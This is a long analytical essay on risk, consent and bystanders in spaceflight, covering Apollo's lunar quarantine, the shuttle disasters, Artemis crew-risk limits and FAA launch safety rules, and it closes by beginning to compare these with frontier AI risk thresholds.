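Apollo's main benefit was political, since Kennedy had wanted to show that the United States could outdo the Soviet Union. It also gave scientists lunar rocks and many people a sense of wonder. An estimated 600 million people, about a fifth of humanity, followed the first landing, and many observers have linked Apollo 8's view of the Earth to the growth of environmental activism. These gains were real and widespread, but they are hard to compare with the program's $25 billion cost. Anyone who cites Apollo as a great risk that was worth taking is counting pride and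 wonder as a large part of the benefit.

### What the astronauts agreed to

The Apollo astronauts came closer to giving free and informed consent than the crews of any of the earlier voyages. Twenty-four men flew to the Moon, most of them former test pilots who understood the machines and could turn down a flight. Of the Apollo 8 crew, Frank Borman accepted at once because he saw the programme as a kind of war and wanted his country to win. James Lovell thought the adventure alone was worth the risk. William Anders was prepared to go if he had two chances in three of coming back, and he thought the real odds were much better. Borman also helped plan the flight, so unlike Magellan's sailors he had some control over the risk he was taking.

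But if Young was right, NASA kept its estimates from the astronauts whose lives were at risk. That falls short of informed consent even if the estimates were wrong. Withholding them may have made little difference to the astronauts, whose private guesses were often gloomy too, and Young said the 20% figure did not affect his thinking. The public, which was paying for the flights, probably knew less about the danger than the astronauts did.

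The astronauts' families also lived with the risk. Anders worried more about his family than about himself. Susan Borman hid her fears from her husband but told Kraft that the fire would seem minor once a crew was stranded in lunar orbit. Webb asked Paine to consider the same possibility before he approved the flight. Being stranded would have been a horrible way for three men to die, and it might have ended the programme, but the harm was clearly limited because the country would have carried on. The astronauts also shared in the rewards, since those who came home were famous for life.

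Other people took risks for the programme without becoming famous. Counting training accidents, eight NASA astronauts died during the 1960s, and a worker named William Estes died in an accident on a launch pad.

Apollo also exposed people outside the program to some danger. Apollo 13's lander carried a capsule of plutonium to power instruments on the Moon, and the capsule re-entered the Earth's atmosphere after the mission was aborted. Safety staff had considered this possibility before Apollo 11 and concluded that the capsule would survive. Rice reports that Apollo 13's capsule released no radioactive material. NASA also had to consider whether a returning crew might bring living microbes back from the Moon.

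## Apollo's quarantine: a small danger to everyone on Earth

NASA was slow to take seriously the risk of back contamination, the transfer of harmful organisms from another world to Earth. In 1959 a working group planning lunar science for the agency wanted the first crew to collect rocks. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) recounts that no one in the group suggested the rocks might be dangerous. By 1966 Congress was paying for a laboratory to isolate the rocks and the men who would handle them.

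The warnings came mostly from outside NASA. The Space Science Board, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in 1962 that alien organisms could be "a disaster of enormous significance to mankind". Carl Sagan, then a little-known astronomer, thought harmful lunar microbes very unlikely, but he argued that any that existed might multiply explosively in Earth's milder conditions and that it would be irresponsible to take the chance. In July 1964 a conference of health, agriculture, army and space officials concluded that nobody could rationally rule out life on the Moon. It said lunar organisms might kill living things on Earth outright or outgrow them, as crabgrass takes over a lawn.

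They could not rule it out because nobody had yet examined a piece of the Moon. The surface was plainly hostile to life, but microbes might have survived underneath. Earlier contacts between separated populations had also caused epidemics. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) describes those that followed Columbus and a smaller one from 1875, when the king of Fiji visited Australia and caught measles, a disease that rarely killed Australians but went on to kill 40,000 of his people.

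### The agencies and their powers

Three parts of the federal government claimed authority over returning astronauts. The Public Health Service could keep communicable diseases out of the country, the Department of Agriculture was responsible for crops and livestock, and the Department of the Interior was responsible for fish and wildlife. In 1965 James Goddard, who ran the government's disease centre in Atlanta (now the CDC), warned NASA that health officials would refuse the astronauts entry unless it drastically changed its recovery plans. He thought a proper quarantine might cost $50 million. NASA's managers conceded that they were "morally obligated" to prevent contamination. The health service had also wanted the samples cleared first at an isolated station abroad, which would have put the people living nearby at most risk, but it gave way.

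In early 1966 these agencies, the National Academy and NASA formed the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, under David Sencer of the disease centre. The regulators insisted on dropping the word "advisory" from its title. But after more than eighteen months of negotiation, they gave up much of their power in an agreement of August 1967. They promised to do nothing that might affect the lunar programme unless the committee recommended it unanimously. NASA sat on the committee, so it had a veto. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might weaken containment, but with an exception for mission safety that could cover almost anything. The regulators could still refuse to certify the laboratory, and they used that threat.

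### From the Moon to Houston

The quarantine was supposed to begin on the Moon. The astronauts would brush the dust off their suits, leave some of their outer gear behind and vacuum the cabin. On the way home, the capsule's air would pass through canisters of lithium hydroxide 180 times a day, and the canisters would catch about half the particles on each pass.

The committee wanted a ship to lift the capsule from the Pacific with its hatch still shut and put it straight into a sealed van. Under the plan NASA finally used, a swimmer would open the hatch, throw in isolation suits and close the hatch while the astronauts dressed. They would then climb into a raft, where the swimmers would scrub them with disinfectant. A helicopter would take them to the aircraft carrier USS *Hornet* and a converted Airstream holiday trailer, where fans kept the air pressure low so that any leak would draw air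 in. The trailer would travel by ship, plane and lorry to Houston with the men still inside.

The astronauts went to the Lunar Receiving Laboratory, which had living quarters for them and rooms for studying the rocks. The laboratory filtered and heat-treated the air leaving its isolated areas, and technicians handled the samples through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets. They exposed plants, animals and tissue cultures to lunar material and watched for anything unusual. The astronauts could leave 21 days after their first exposure to lunar material if they stayed healthy and the tests found nothing.

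The biologists wanted about 1.2 kg of rock for these tests, which annoyed the geologists, who thought it a waste. In February 1967 the committee decided to look only for infectious organisms, not for life in general. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, Wolf Vishniac, the Academy's representative, had argued that alien organisms, if they existed, would reach Earth sooner or later anyway. The change made the work manageable, but it addressed the fear of a plague much better than the fear of something like crab grass.

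### Degroot's account of the failures

Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, went back through the archives for a 2023 paper in the journal *Isis*. He concluded that the quarantine protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed" (quoted in Felton, 2023, *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined*). He thinks the kinds of microbe people expected on the Moon would probably have got past every barrier.

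The astronauts would have been the first to catch anything. Moon dust got all over the lander and irritated their skin and lungs, so they slept in their helmets and gloves. Their vacuum cleaner, a brush attached to an exhaust hose, didn't remove the dust from their suits well.

The capsule vented its air into the atmosphere at about 3,000 metres on the way down. In 1968, after the committee objected, engineers considered filtering this air but rejected a filter of about 14 kg as too heavy, according to the National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*. In the Pacific, the swimmer opened the floating capsule's hatch. The recovery team wiped iodine around the vents, but this could not reach anything already in the air or the sea. The isolation suits had salt water inside when the men took them off, so they had probably leaked too. Michael Collins, who had stayed in orbit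 during the landing, later made fun of the arrangement, pointing out that you have to open the hatch and then "All the damn germs come out!", in a clip described in *Apollo 11 Moon Landing Had a Plan for Lunar Germs*.

The laboratory also leaked. Technicians suspected a slow leak in a cabinet glove before they opened the first box of rocks, but they went ahead the next day because it had not got worse. A photographic technician picked up a film magazine and found his hand black with Moon dust. More gloves tore, and on 6 August a faulty steriliser sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. By the end, 24 people had gone into quarantine. After Apollo 12, a cut glove sent 11 more people into quarantine, and some other exposed people ran off before the guards arrived.

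All of this was foreseeable, because every laboratory in the building had at least one break in containment during a month-long rehearsal in March 1969. John Hodge, who had led an inspection of the building, suggested testing it with the organism that causes Q fever, an illness that is rarely fatal but puts people in bed for days. Managers and the committee refused because a leak might have made much of Houston ill. Their caution is understandable, but it shows how little they trusted the building. The staff signed certificates that their own areas were ready, the last of them less than a day before splashdown, and the committee made no further inspection.

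Carter judges the laboratory less harshly. He says it worked well as a containment facility, although two breaks in containment put six of its staff into quarantine. He thinks it debatable whether it could have held a deadly germ. Isolating exposed staff is part of a quarantine's purpose, and Degroot's case is much stronger at the hatch, where anything that escaped did so before the laboratory could contain it. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, said that if the capsule had carried organisms able to breed in the ocean, "we would have been toast".

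### Three astronauts and everyone else

NASA had safety reasons to open the hatch. Engineers calculated that a crew could not survive in a poorly ventilated capsule floating in tropical water without extra cooling. Lifting the capsule with the men inside was also dangerous, because in open sea the load on a ship's crane might reach 44,000 pounds, above the safety limit of 32,000. Recovery crews had also seen ships drift into spacecraft during practice. In Madan's *The moments that could have accidentally ended humanity*, the journalist Richard Fisher gives a less serious reason, saying officials wanted to make three hot and uncomfortable men more comfortable.

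By July 1969, keeping the hatch shut might well have killed the astronauts. But the committee had raised the problem in 1966, when NASA still had time to change the design. NASA studied two ways of fitting a filter to the capsule's ventilation and rejected both as impractical. Water-cooled clothing would have added about 36 kg and barely kept the men cool enough, while a more powerful fan would have added about 213 kg. Vishniac then proposed that swimmers attach a filter and fans from outside, but NASA turned that down because of the danger to the swimmers. NASA therefore put the spacecraft's weight and the launch date, as well as the crew's lives, ahead of protecting the planet. Vishniac complained that the programme's "irresistible progress" was brushing the quarantine aside.

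According to the National Academies, one guideline stated that "The preservation of human life should take precedence over the maintenance of quarantine." If an astronaut fell too ill for the laboratory to treat, doctors would break the quarantine, so someone infected with a dangerous lunar germ could have ended up in a hospital. Taken literally, the guideline was muddled, because the quarantine was itself meant to preserve human life, and the guideline covered only the three astronauts' lives.

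NASA's history says the agency consistently chose to guard against the more likely but smaller harm because staff did not really believe in Moon germs and knew the astronauts personally.

George Mueller told Congress in March 1966 that the chance of bringing back deadly material was one in a hundred million. Within months he was saying one in a billion. Expected casualties are calculated by multiplying the number of people harmed in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then adding the results. If the lower figure was right and the material would have killed all of the roughly 3.6 billion people alive in 1969, the expected casualties were about 3.6 deaths, more than the whole crew. If a sealed recovery with adequate cooling had a 1 in 100 chance of killing all three astronauts, it would have added 0.03 expected deaths. On those figures, the sealed recovery was the better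 choice even if it removed only a tenth of the danger from the Moon.

This argument deserves only limited weight. Mueller's odds had changed tenfold without any new evidence, which suggests that they were guesses, and most of the disasters people imagined would have left some people alive. But if NASA believed its own figures, those figures did not justify its actions.

### What officials told the public

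Few people paid attention to the quarantine until late 1968, when magazines began to write about it. Then Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain*, about a deadly organism from space, became a bestseller, and thousands of worried people wrote to NASA. Officials told reporters that contamination was extremely unlikely and that they were taking every precaution. When someone asked what would happen if the laboratory found something, Walter Kemmerer, the doctor in charge of its quarantine planning, joked that they would "panic", then said they would extend the quarantine and work on defences.

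The first half of the reassurance was fair, since most scientists thought the danger tiny, but the second half was untrue because NASA had turned down several precautions. According to History News Network's *Science Historian*, Degroot found that officials knew the quarantine would probably fail against a real lunar organism and oversold it anyway. He thinks people working on scientific projects more widely tend to play down unlikely dangers to everybody, which are hard to deal with, and work on smaller, likelier problems instead.

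The weaknesses were public before the flight, though. Time's *Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?* reported that organisms might escape when the capsule vented and the hatch opened. It also quoted the Cornell microbiologist Martin Alexander, who considered the plans hopelessly inadequate. People in the programme had told him, "Of course, it's a sham, but what else could we do?" NASA did not disclose most of this, but an attentive reader could have learned it from the press in time to object.

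### Was the danger already negligible?

Christopher Kraft of flight operations never accepted that there was a problem. He later called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory" and blamed a few scientists for raising a false alarm. Many geologists agreed with him at the time. If they were right, the leaks hardly mattered and opening the hatch was sensible.

They were right about the Moon, but the question is how sure anyone could have been in July 1969. There were good arguments for their view. The surface has no air, and the first crews would dig only a few inches into it. A microbe that had evolved without animals would probably be bad at infecting them. Pieces of the Moon have also been falling to Earth as meteorites for a very long time without obvious harm, but that argument came too late because nobody identified one until the 1980s.

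However, the infection argument doesn't cover an organism that lives freely in seawater. Not everyone was as confident as Mueller, either. Fisher quotes one influential scientist of the time who put the chance of the mission returning without lunar organisms at perhaps 99%, and thought the remaining 1% too large to be complacent about. That 1% is ten million times Mueller's lower figure, though Mueller was talking only about deadly organisms. When informed people disagree that much, it is fair to call the danger "very unlikely" but too strong to call it "negligible".

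If the danger was negligible, NASA's quarantine wasted money and made the astronauts miserable, and if it wasn't, the agency needed something better. Partial protection helps much less against something that reproduces than against many other dangers. A filter that stops half of a poison roughly halves the dose, but a few surviving organisms may be enough to start an outbreak.

Once scientists had evidence, the committee did respond to it. The tests on Apollo 11 and Apollo 12 found no lunar life, and in early 1970 the committee recommended ending the crew quarantine. The Space Science Board wanted to keep it for Apollo 13, which was going to a different kind of terrain, so NASA kept it for that flight and for Apollo 14, which took over the same landing site. When those samples also proved harmless, George Low, by then acting administrator, ended the quarantine in April 1971. (One result briefly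 complicated matters. Apollo 12 had brought back a camera from an old probe, and the laboratory found ordinary human mouth bacteria inside. At the time scientists thought they had survived on the Moon for nearly three years, but the laboratory staff may have put them there.)

### Samples from Mars

Precautions against carrying life between worlds, in either direction, are now called planetary protection. In 1967 the United States adopted an international standard that allowed at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a planet of biological interest with organisms from Earth. The current rules sort missions into categories. According to Scientific American, the Moon has been in category II since 2008, which requires only modest precautions, while category V covers missions that bring material back to Earth. Samples from a world that might be habitable, such as Mars, are subject to strict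 rules.

Mars is a far more plausible home for microbes than the Moon was. Stanford University's *'Planetary quarantine' report reviews risks of alien contamination of Earth* describes plans to seal Martian rocks inside three or four layers of containment and handle them like the Ebola virus until tests show they are safe. The scientist interviewed considers the chance that the rocks carry a harmful organism extremely low. A robotic mission can contain its samples much better than Apollo did, since nobody inside the capsule needs air. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Black swans from MARS?* (2023) noted that the high-security laboratory for these samples had not yet been designed. Mueller had admitted to Congress that NASA also saw the need for its lunar laboratory too late, in 1964 when it should have done so in 1961, and the delay explains some of the frantic work of 1969.

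In May 2026 Frederick Moxley, a former Pentagon adviser, and Anthony Ricciardi, who studies invasive species at McGill University, proposed keeping such samples off the Earth. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* describes their plan for an automated laboratory on the Moon, which would release material only after sterilising it. They say the probability of a disaster is "largely unknowable". They also worry about microbes from Earth changing during long flights, and cite a species on the International Space Station that had developed drug-resistant strains.

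Quarantine on the Moon is attractive because a leak there would release organisms into a vacuum rather than an ocean. But it would cost far more than the filters NASA once rejected, and it would work better for rocks than for people. People who had been to Mars would have to come home eventually, and if one fell ill, doctors would again have to choose between treating the patient and maintaining the quarantine.

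### A venture with bystanders everywhere

In every earlier case in this history, the danger could not reach some people. During Apollo, a lunar organism that could spread through air or seawater might have reached anyone. Of the 3.6 billion people at risk, only the three astronauts, who were exposed first, had volunteered.

No one had asked them, either. Americans had some say through Congress, where the House passed the bill that included the laboratory by 349 votes to 10. People in other countries had none, although the capsule came down in an ocean that many of them shared. The knowledge and excitement from the landing spread widely, but the United States got most of the prestige and made all the decisions.

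Nobody knew whether the worst case would be survivable or its harm bounded. An unknown organism might have killed nobody, some fish, or a great many people, and there was no way to set an upper limit beforehand. The probability of harm was tiny. But outsiders could tolerate Magellan's or Scott's gamble because even the worst result would not harm them, which was not true of Apollo.

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, scientists calculated whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and decided it would not. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this episode in *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival. Fisher reports Ord's complaints that no disinterested outsider checked the calculations and that there is no evidence any elected representative heard about the danger. Apollo did better on both counts. Outsiders raised the alarm, a senator questioned NASA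 about it in public, and several agencies with no stake in reaching the Moon joined the committee.

The government recognised a danger that nobody had ever seen, and acted on little more than an argument. The laboratory accounted for less than a tenth of one per cent of Apollo's cost. The trouble began when the safeguards interfered with the mission. On 7 April 1969 Sencer wrote to NASA's administrator that opening the capsule at sea violated the concept of containment, but he agreed to the plan on condition that the crew cleaned the cabin carefully. Carter thinks Sencer did not want to be remembered as the man who had kept the United States from reaching the Moon by the end of the decade.

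## From the Shuttle to Artemis: separate limits for crews and the public

When NASA opened Apollo 11's capsule at sea, it protected the crew and accepted a remote danger to everyone else. American launch rules now put the public first. They keep the danger to people on the ground below strict numerical limits, but let those on board accept almost any risk once they know about it. That works only if crews get honest information about the risks, which the space shuttle's managers could not provide.

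On 28 January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, letting a flame reach the main fuel tank. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

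Feynman compared these figures with the history of solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials rejected the comparison. They argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

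NASA had calculated some odds for the shuttle, but mainly to protect the public. Jones explains that the agency had to do numerical studies because the shuttle was due to launch *Galileo*, a space probe containing plutonium that an accident could scatter. The first study found that solid boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA replaced that figure with an assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, and called this engineering judgement. The Air Force objected that NASA had gathered data and then disregarded it.

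The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, about one for every 67 flights. At the managers' odds, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%. But the flight record alone could not have settled the argument before *Challenger*. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing anyone, and a vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight has about a 79% chance of doing that. The condition of the boosters recovered after those flights was a better warning.

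### How damage came to look normal

The shuttle's O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, but on several flights hot gas burned partway into them or leaked past. The shuttle came home safely each time, and officials reviewing later flights took this as evidence that the damage was tolerable. After one flight, the erosion was a third of the ring's radius deep. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

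Feynman answered with the example of a bridge. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not meant to crack. Nobody understood why the O-rings eroded more on some flights than on others, so nobody could rule out that the next case would be three times worse. NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but some of the measurements used to derive it were twice the predicted values.

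He found a similar drift in the shuttle's main engines. Civil aviation officials counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had failed. Managers again put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 100,000, while an independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this process the "normalization of deviance". People see something that ought to alarm them, nothing terrible follows, and they come to treat it as routine. They then judge the next, slightly worse case against that routine instead of the original design. According to Jones, Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking the rules under pressure, but concluded that they had mostly followed them, classing the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk through the normal procedure. Engineers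 warned against launching *Challenger* in unusually cold weather, but the procedure required numerical evidence to stop a launch, and they could not prove that this one was unsafe.

The same thing happened with *Columbia*. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank for years without causing a disaster. In 2003 a piece damaged the left wing's heat protection, and the seven astronauts died on re-entry. The investigators found that NASA had not fixed the organisational problems behind the *Challenger* accident.

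Jones puts more emphasis on the shuttle's design. The crew sat beside the rockets instead of above them, protected by fragile heat-resistant tiles and with no escape system. Vaughan explains why NASA kept flying with two known faults, while Jones explains why so many faults could kill the crew. NASA probably needed to fix both its organisation and the shuttle's design, because a more alert NASA might have saved *Challenger* and *Columbia* but would still have been flying a dangerous vehicle.

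### What the crew had agreed to

*Challenger*'s crew included Christa McAuliffe, a high-school teacher from New Hampshire whom NASA had chosen from about 11,000 applicants to give lessons from orbit. Her consent was free, since she had volunteered, trained for months and could have withdrawn, but it is much less clear that her consent was informed.

In the mid-1980s an average American had roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of dying on the roads. A shuttle flight was about as dangerous as two or three weeks of that risk according to the managers' estimate, and as dangerous as fifty years of it according to the engineers'. A reasonable person might accept either risk, but agreeing to fly based on the managers' estimate doesn't mean accepting the much higher risk the engineers estimated.

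Magellan and his sailors had also misjudged their danger, but in 1986 some people who reported to NASA's managers had a much better estimate than the official one. Career astronauts could at least discount the official figure, since many were engineers or test pilots with their own sources of information. A teacher had to rely far more on what NASA told her. Consent depends more on the honesty and competence of whoever supplies the estimate when volunteers are less able to check it.

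McAuliffe might have flown even if she had known the real odds. Barbara Morgan, the teacher who trained as her backup, flew on the shuttle in 2007, after two crews had died. Morgan's decision shows that the real odds did not deter every volunteer, but we can't infer from it what McAuliffe would have decided. She was entitled to know the real odds whether or not they would have changed her mind.

### Limits for today's crews

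NASA now limits the calculated probability of losing a crew. When private companies carry astronauts to the International Space Station under its commercial crew programme, that probability may average no more than 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. The climb to orbit and the return through the atmosphere may each account for at most 1 in 1,000. That leaves about 1 in 590 for the seven months in between, when, for example, orbital debris might hit the capsule.

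The thresholds are much looser for Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. Spaceflight Now's report on the inspector general's review of March 2026 gives the allowed risk of losing the crew on the first two landing missions as 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 from launch to splashdown. That leaves roughly 1 in 120 for the journey out and back. The limits allow a landing crew about nine times the risk of a station crew, and more than twice the risk shuttle crews actually faced. The same review puts the risk for Apollo higher, at 1 in 10. NASA wants to attempt two landings in 2028. If both missions carried the maximum allowed risk, the chance of losing at least one crew would be nearly 7%.

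The shuttle's figure is a count of what happened, while the others are calculations whose reliability depends on the tests behind them. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) describes several gaps in the plans for the landers. The uncrewed test landings don't have to include life support or airlocks. SpaceX's test also doesn't have to include the lift that will carry astronauts about 35 metres down from their cabin, although they will have no other way back in if it jams. NASA officials said they left out life support after weighing risk, cost and schedule.

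NASA and SpaceX also disagree about whether the lander gives astronauts enough manual control. Slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, but NASA requires the landers to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees. In *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, NASA's Office of Inspector General credits the agency with working to prevent accidents but finds that its analysis of how a crew might survive one is incomplete.

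### Artemis II

The first crewed Artemis flight did not attempt a landing, so the 1 in 30 figure does not apply to it. Four astronauts left Earth on 1 April 2026, flew round the Moon and splashed down off San Diego on 10 April. They travelled farther from Earth than anyone before them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artemis II crew splashes down off San Diego coast* (2026). Interaksyon's *Splashdown of Artemis II astronauts concludes 10-day moon mission* (2026) calls the return through the atmosphere a key test of the capsule's heat shield.

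Chunks of the heat shield had broken off during re-entry on Artemis I, an earlier flight without a crew, and a similar shield was already on the next capsule. Stahl (2026) describes NASA's response in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*. Engineers spent more than a year looking for the cause and concluded that the shield's material was not porous enough to let gas escape, so pressure had built up inside and cracked it. They decided to keep the shield and fly a steeper descent to avoid the heating that had caused the problem. Several former astronauts objected. NASA asked an outside team led by Paul Hill, a former director of mission operations, to review the plan. Hill had expected to reject it.

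A vital part had not performed as expected, the capsule had survived, and NASA proposed to use the part again. Feynman had complained that officials in the O-ring case accepted damage they did not understand. This time NASA stopped, found a physical explanation and changed the flight to fit it. Hill's team came away reassured, though Hill also told Stahl that anyone who called the flight safe "does not understand the risks". The safe return is only weak evidence that the team was right.

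The blog post that retold John Young's story about Apollo's hidden odds was a defence of flying Artemis II, and it does not discuss AI. Its author lists the rocket's fuel leaks, a battery fault in the launch escape system and doubts about the heat shield, but thinks NASA was right to launch. The author argues that life in rich countries has become so safe that few people can tolerate a real risk. Making ordinary life this safe took centuries, and nobody has yet made spaceflight as safe.

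That is a fair answer to people who were shocked that the danger was not close to zero. Nobody would fly in space if crews had to wait until it was as safe as air travel. But the essay also treats the danger as part of what makes exploration worthwhile, which seems wrong, because flying round the Moon would have been just as great an achievement with a tenth of the risk. The essay doesn't discuss the people underneath the rocket, which is reasonable because other rules protect them.

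### What the law requires for people on board

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States. A company must show that it can launch without endangering the public or other people's property. FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, a draft guidance document, explains that this oversight does not cover the safety of people on board. The law currently forbids the agency to regulate their safety, except after events that injure them or put them in serious danger.

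Passengers get disclosure instead. eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006), the current Part 460 of the federal space regulations, requires the company to tell each paying or invited passenger in writing about every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure them, and that there are also unknown hazards. The company must state that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and give the number of people who have flown in space, the number who have died or been seriously injured, and its own vehicle's record. Passengers must have a chance to ask questions before they sign a statement that they understand the risk and are going voluntarily. For employees who fly as crew, the disclosure rules require only the notice that the vehicle is uncertified.

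The draft guidance closes some obvious loopholes. Nobody under 18 can consent, a parent can't consent for them, and the company can't leave the explanation to somebody else. But it lets companies describe hazards in very general terms. If an engine pump is dangerous, the company need only disclose a hazard in the propulsion system. The draft also leaves the Apollo 1 fire out of the national safety record because nobody intended to launch that day.

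These rules might not have helped McAuliffe. They don't require an estimate of the odds, so the company could have left out the figure of 1 in 100,000, but the shuttle's record before her flight was 24 launches without a death. The O-rings might have been listed only as a propulsion hazard, though their erosion might also have counted as a reportable mishap if the FAA had judged it dangerous enough. A form can ensure that passengers are told about the danger in general, but it can't include risks that the company doesn't know about or has persuaded itself to dismiss.

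These consent rules don't cover government astronauts, whom NASA protects with its own requirements. Private passengers, who probably know less about rockets than NASA's astronauts, fly with no numerical limit on their risk.

### What the law requires for everyone else

When *Columbia* broke up, its debris fell across Texas and Louisiana, where the people living under the flight path had not agreed to the risk. The debris hurt nobody on the ground, although two men later died in a helicopter crash while searching for the wreckage.

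For people in that position, the law sets numerical limits on risk. Section 450.101, as it stood in August 2026 in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, limits expected public casualties to 0.0001 per launch, counting debris, toxic gas and blast. A casualty is a death or serious injury, and no individual member of the public may face more than a one in a million chance of becoming one. The same two limits apply separately to a re-entry from orbit.

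Both limits are necessary. If 30,000 people in a town each faced a one in a million risk, the expected casualties would be 0.03, which is 300 times the collective limit. The collective limit allows a launch to expose only about 100 people to the maximum individual risk. Without the individual limit, a company could meet the collective one while putting nearly all the risk on a single household.

An average can also hide the risk of a catastrophe. Expected casualties are 0.0001 both for a failure that has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and injures one person in every hundred occurrences, and for an accident that has a one in a million chance of happening and injures 100 people at once. The regulations therefore include a further test that assumes the failure has happened. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, the company must have a way to abort the flight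 or must have demonstrated that the vehicle is reliable enough. The accident that injures 100 people exceeds this threshold however unlikely it is, which matters for any similar limits on AI.

These limits are policy choices. An older rule for reusable vehicles set the collective limit at 0.00003 per mission. The current limit is more than three times as high, but it also covers toxic gas and blast, and launch and re-entry now have separate limits. The individual limit has stayed at one in a million.

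The rules may soon change again. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the transport secretary to reconsider, amend or rescind the launch licensing regulations where appropriate. On 6 October 2026 the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* set out proposals to simplify applications, mostly by combining or dropping duplicate analyses. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes three more proposals, issued in November, on accidents that could injure several people at once. Public comment on them runs until 9 December, and none is in force yet. A fourth document took effect immediately but only corrects errors.

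One of the three proposals would let a company skip the casualty calculation for a vehicle that falls from orbit without control. The company would have to show that the vehicle would break into pieces too small and scattered to hurt several people in one event. Another proposal would let a company switch off the ability to abort during one phase of a flight and switch it back on for a later phase.

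The third would settle confusion about what companies must calculate when a rocket goes off course. They would average the harm from aborted flights and from flights that stray, and the result must not exceed 0.01 casualties. Suppose the abort works nine times in ten and then causes 0.005 casualties, but the tenth time the rocket strays and causes 0.05. The average is 0.0095, which passes, although the stray flight alone causes five times the limit. The FAA presents this as a clarification, and it may be a reasonable one, but companies that had been testing the two outcomes separately would face a less strict test.

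None of the November proposals would raise the main limits of 0.0001 and one in a million, but the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* also announces a major overhaul of the regulations for 2027, so they may still change.

### How much more danger a volunteer may face

The limits for crews and for the public can be put on one scale.

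| Who is at risk | Highest permitted risk | Compared with a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public, one launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Worker on a neighbouring operation, one launch | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| Station astronaut, climb to orbit | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |
| Station astronaut, whole 210-day mission | 1 in 270 | About 3,700 times |
| Astronaut on an early Artemis landing mission | 1 in 30 | About 33,000 times |
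| Private passenger | No numerical limit | No ceiling |

The third row is the fairest comparison because it covers the same stage of flight as the bystander's limit. During the climb to orbit, the risk allowed for an astronaut is a thousand times the risk allowed for someone watching from a beach. The gap is somewhat larger than that, since the crew's limit counts only deaths and the public's includes serious injuries. For a crew of four, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everyone means 0.004 expected deaths, 40 times the expected casualties allowed among the entire public.

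Neither standard would make sense for the other group. Nobody could fly if astronauts had to be protected as well as bystanders are, and applying the Artemis crew limit to a town of 30,000 people would allow a launch expected to kill 1,000 of them.

The limits differ because people may accept for themselves a danger that nobody else may impose on them. Astronauts know roughly what they face, can refuse, and get something they want from the flight. A family under the flight path has made no such choice, so the law limits its risk to a level that hardly adds to the dangers of ordinary life. Workers on neighbouring operations fall in between, because they chose to work near rockets but did not choose this particular launch.

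The law allows companies to impose a small risk on bystanders without asking them, and the limit applies to each launch separately. Somebody living near a site with 100 launches a year could lawfully face a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 annually, which is far below what any crew accepts but no longer negligible.

When the interests of the crew and the public conflict, the public comes first. In 1986 the shuttle's boosters and fuel tank carried explosive charges so that an officer on the ground could destroy them if they headed for a populated area, even with astronauts aboard. After *Challenger* broke up, its two boosters kept flying, and the officer used the charges to destroy them.

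## Frontier AI: who is exposed and whether the harm could be contained

A launch company can map the people its rocket might hit, and American law limits the danger to them, but nobody can draw such a map for frontier AI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that AI companies sell their services globally, so harm could occur anywhere and a limit on it may have to cover everyone in the world.

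The staff of AI laboratories are the closest equivalent to a crew, but their work doesn't put them in much more danger than anyone else, whereas a sailor in Magellan's fleet was far more likely to die from the voyage than a clerk in Seville. If an AI system helped somebody start an epidemic, the engineer who trained it and a farmer in Peru would face the same disease, though the engineer would have received a salary and probably some shares for the work.

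### How the danger could spread

Misuse is the simpler route to harm. A model that helps scientists develop medicines may also help terrorists develop toxins, and neither the user nor the victims need to be near the company.

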